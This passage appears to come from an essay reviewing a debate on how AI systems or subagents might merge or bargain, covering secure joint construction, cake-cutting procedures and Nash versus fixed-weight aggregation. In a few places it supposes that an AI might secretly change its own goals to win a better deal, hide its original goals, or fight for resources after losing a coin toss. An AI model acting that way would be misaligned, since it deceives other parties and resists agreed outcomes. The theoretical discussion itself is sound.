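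Another critic argued that two AIs will want a Pareto-optimal merger, one they can't both improve on, and that an expected-utility maximizer can carry it out. In his reply, Ngo compares the merger to a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions and they can't always talk first, some of their choices will clash, and both would be better off if one of them made every decision with the other's interests in mind. Yet few people would trust a spouse with that much power, and democracies accept some inefficiency for the same reason.

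AIs may be able to avoid this problem. In secure joint construction, an idea that goes back to Tim Freeman, two AIs watch each other as they build a replacement that runs source code they have agreed on. They then give it their resources and shut down. If this works, the loser of a coin toss can't take anything back.

Ngo thinks merging works only if the agreed code contains an explicit utility function. If an AI's goals are hidden in a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other AI doesn't know what it is agreeing to. An AI could also change its goals before the merger to get a better deal, for example by making itself furious whenever it doesn't get cake. The other AI might try to work out the original goals from training records, but if both are equally capable, the first may be as good at hiding its goals as the other is at finding them.

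If explicit goals make merging easier, joining a powerful coalition might require people, or AIs that share their values, to simplify their goals before they understand what they want. Ngo gives the example of a small council that controls advanced AI. A dictatorship could join if its dictator got a seat, while the citizens of a democracy might object to giving their leader so much power. This is a reason to look for other ways of cooperating, even if merging into a single maximizer is efficient for those who can do it.

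### Procedures that members will follow

Ngo's alternative is to have subagents bargain over a decision procedure. They can't agree on a complete plan because they can't foresee every choice they will face, but a procedure can cover unforeseen cases. He wants each subagent to do best by following the procedure honestly, and his main example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. Subagents could also vote, divide responsibilities or take turns at random. In a more detailed version, they bet on facts in a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on goals.

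Such procedures can waste a lot of utility. Suppose half of a cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Ann wants only chocolate, and Bob likes both flavours equally. The best arrangement gives Ann all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla, for utilities of (1, 0.5). But if Ann has to cut the cake and doesn't know what Bob likes, she can guarantee herself half of the chocolate only by putting half of it in each piece. If she divides the vanilla evenly too, they get (0.5, 0.5). If they trusted each other, they could avoid this loss by saying what they liked.

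Critics also doubt that a coalition would stay a coalition. One argued that subagents who bargain by Nash's rule could choose a leader at random, which would turn the whole into an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is far from the Pareto frontier. Whether he is right depends on the frontier's shape. With a single cake, a random leader gives each party an expected utility of 1/2, which is on the frontier. On the quarter circle with radius 1, a random leader also gives each party 1/2, but both could get 0.71 without a lottery by building an agent with equal fixed weights. A group that can commit therefore has an efficient way to become a single maximizer in both cases.

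*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies a related question about agents whose parts have different beliefs. Each part assigns probabilities to the outcomes, and its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigned. The whole combines these probabilities into a single distribution. If it takes their weighted average, the parts can't all do at least as well as they would under their own distributions, unless they already agree. This is because averaging conflicting distributions produces one that is more uncertain than they are on average. If the whole takes a weighted geometric mean instead, it is possible for every part to gain.

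The successful method multiplies the parts' probabilities, whereas Nash's rule multiplies their utilities, so this result does not favour Nash's rule. The logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of probabilities is a weighted sum of their logarithms, which here are the parts' utilities. The method therefore ranks outcomes by a fixed-weight sum of utilities. Taking a weighted average of the probabilities instead is equivalent to choosing one part at random and drawing the outcome from its distribution.

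### What still divides the two sides

If the founders of a composite agent agree on the probabilities, bargain once over every possible plan and can commit to the result, they can write the bargain as fixed weights with instructions for ties. Both sides of the debate can then accept the agent's behaviour, but they still disagree about why it should toss a coin. Suppose Dai's AIs build a machine that is indifferent between paperclips and staples and has instructions to toss a coin. Just before the toss, the chance of success with staples rises from 90% to 91%. A machine with fixed weights would skip the toss and make staples, while one that bargains by Nash's rule would still toss the coin. The paperclip AI would agree to the fixed-weight machine only if it expected such changes to help it as often as they hurt it, or if the AIs tossed the coin before building the machine.

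Garrabrant's couple raise the question of which plans the original bargain should cover. If we date the bargain to last week, they should live in Atlanta, and if we date it to a year ago, they should live in Boston. Fixed weights taken from a bargain also depend on its date, so using them doesn't avoid the question. The question is easier to answer for two AIs that merge on a particular day than for a mind whose parts develop gradually or an institution whose members keep changing.

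If the members can't commit, neither approach is secure. The spouse who wanted Boston will reopen the plan, and the AI that lost the toss will fight for its resources. In that case, it may be best to choose a procedure that every member has a reason to follow, even if it wastes half of Ann's chocolate. But the reason to accept this waste is mistrust, which doesn't apply to members who can commit.
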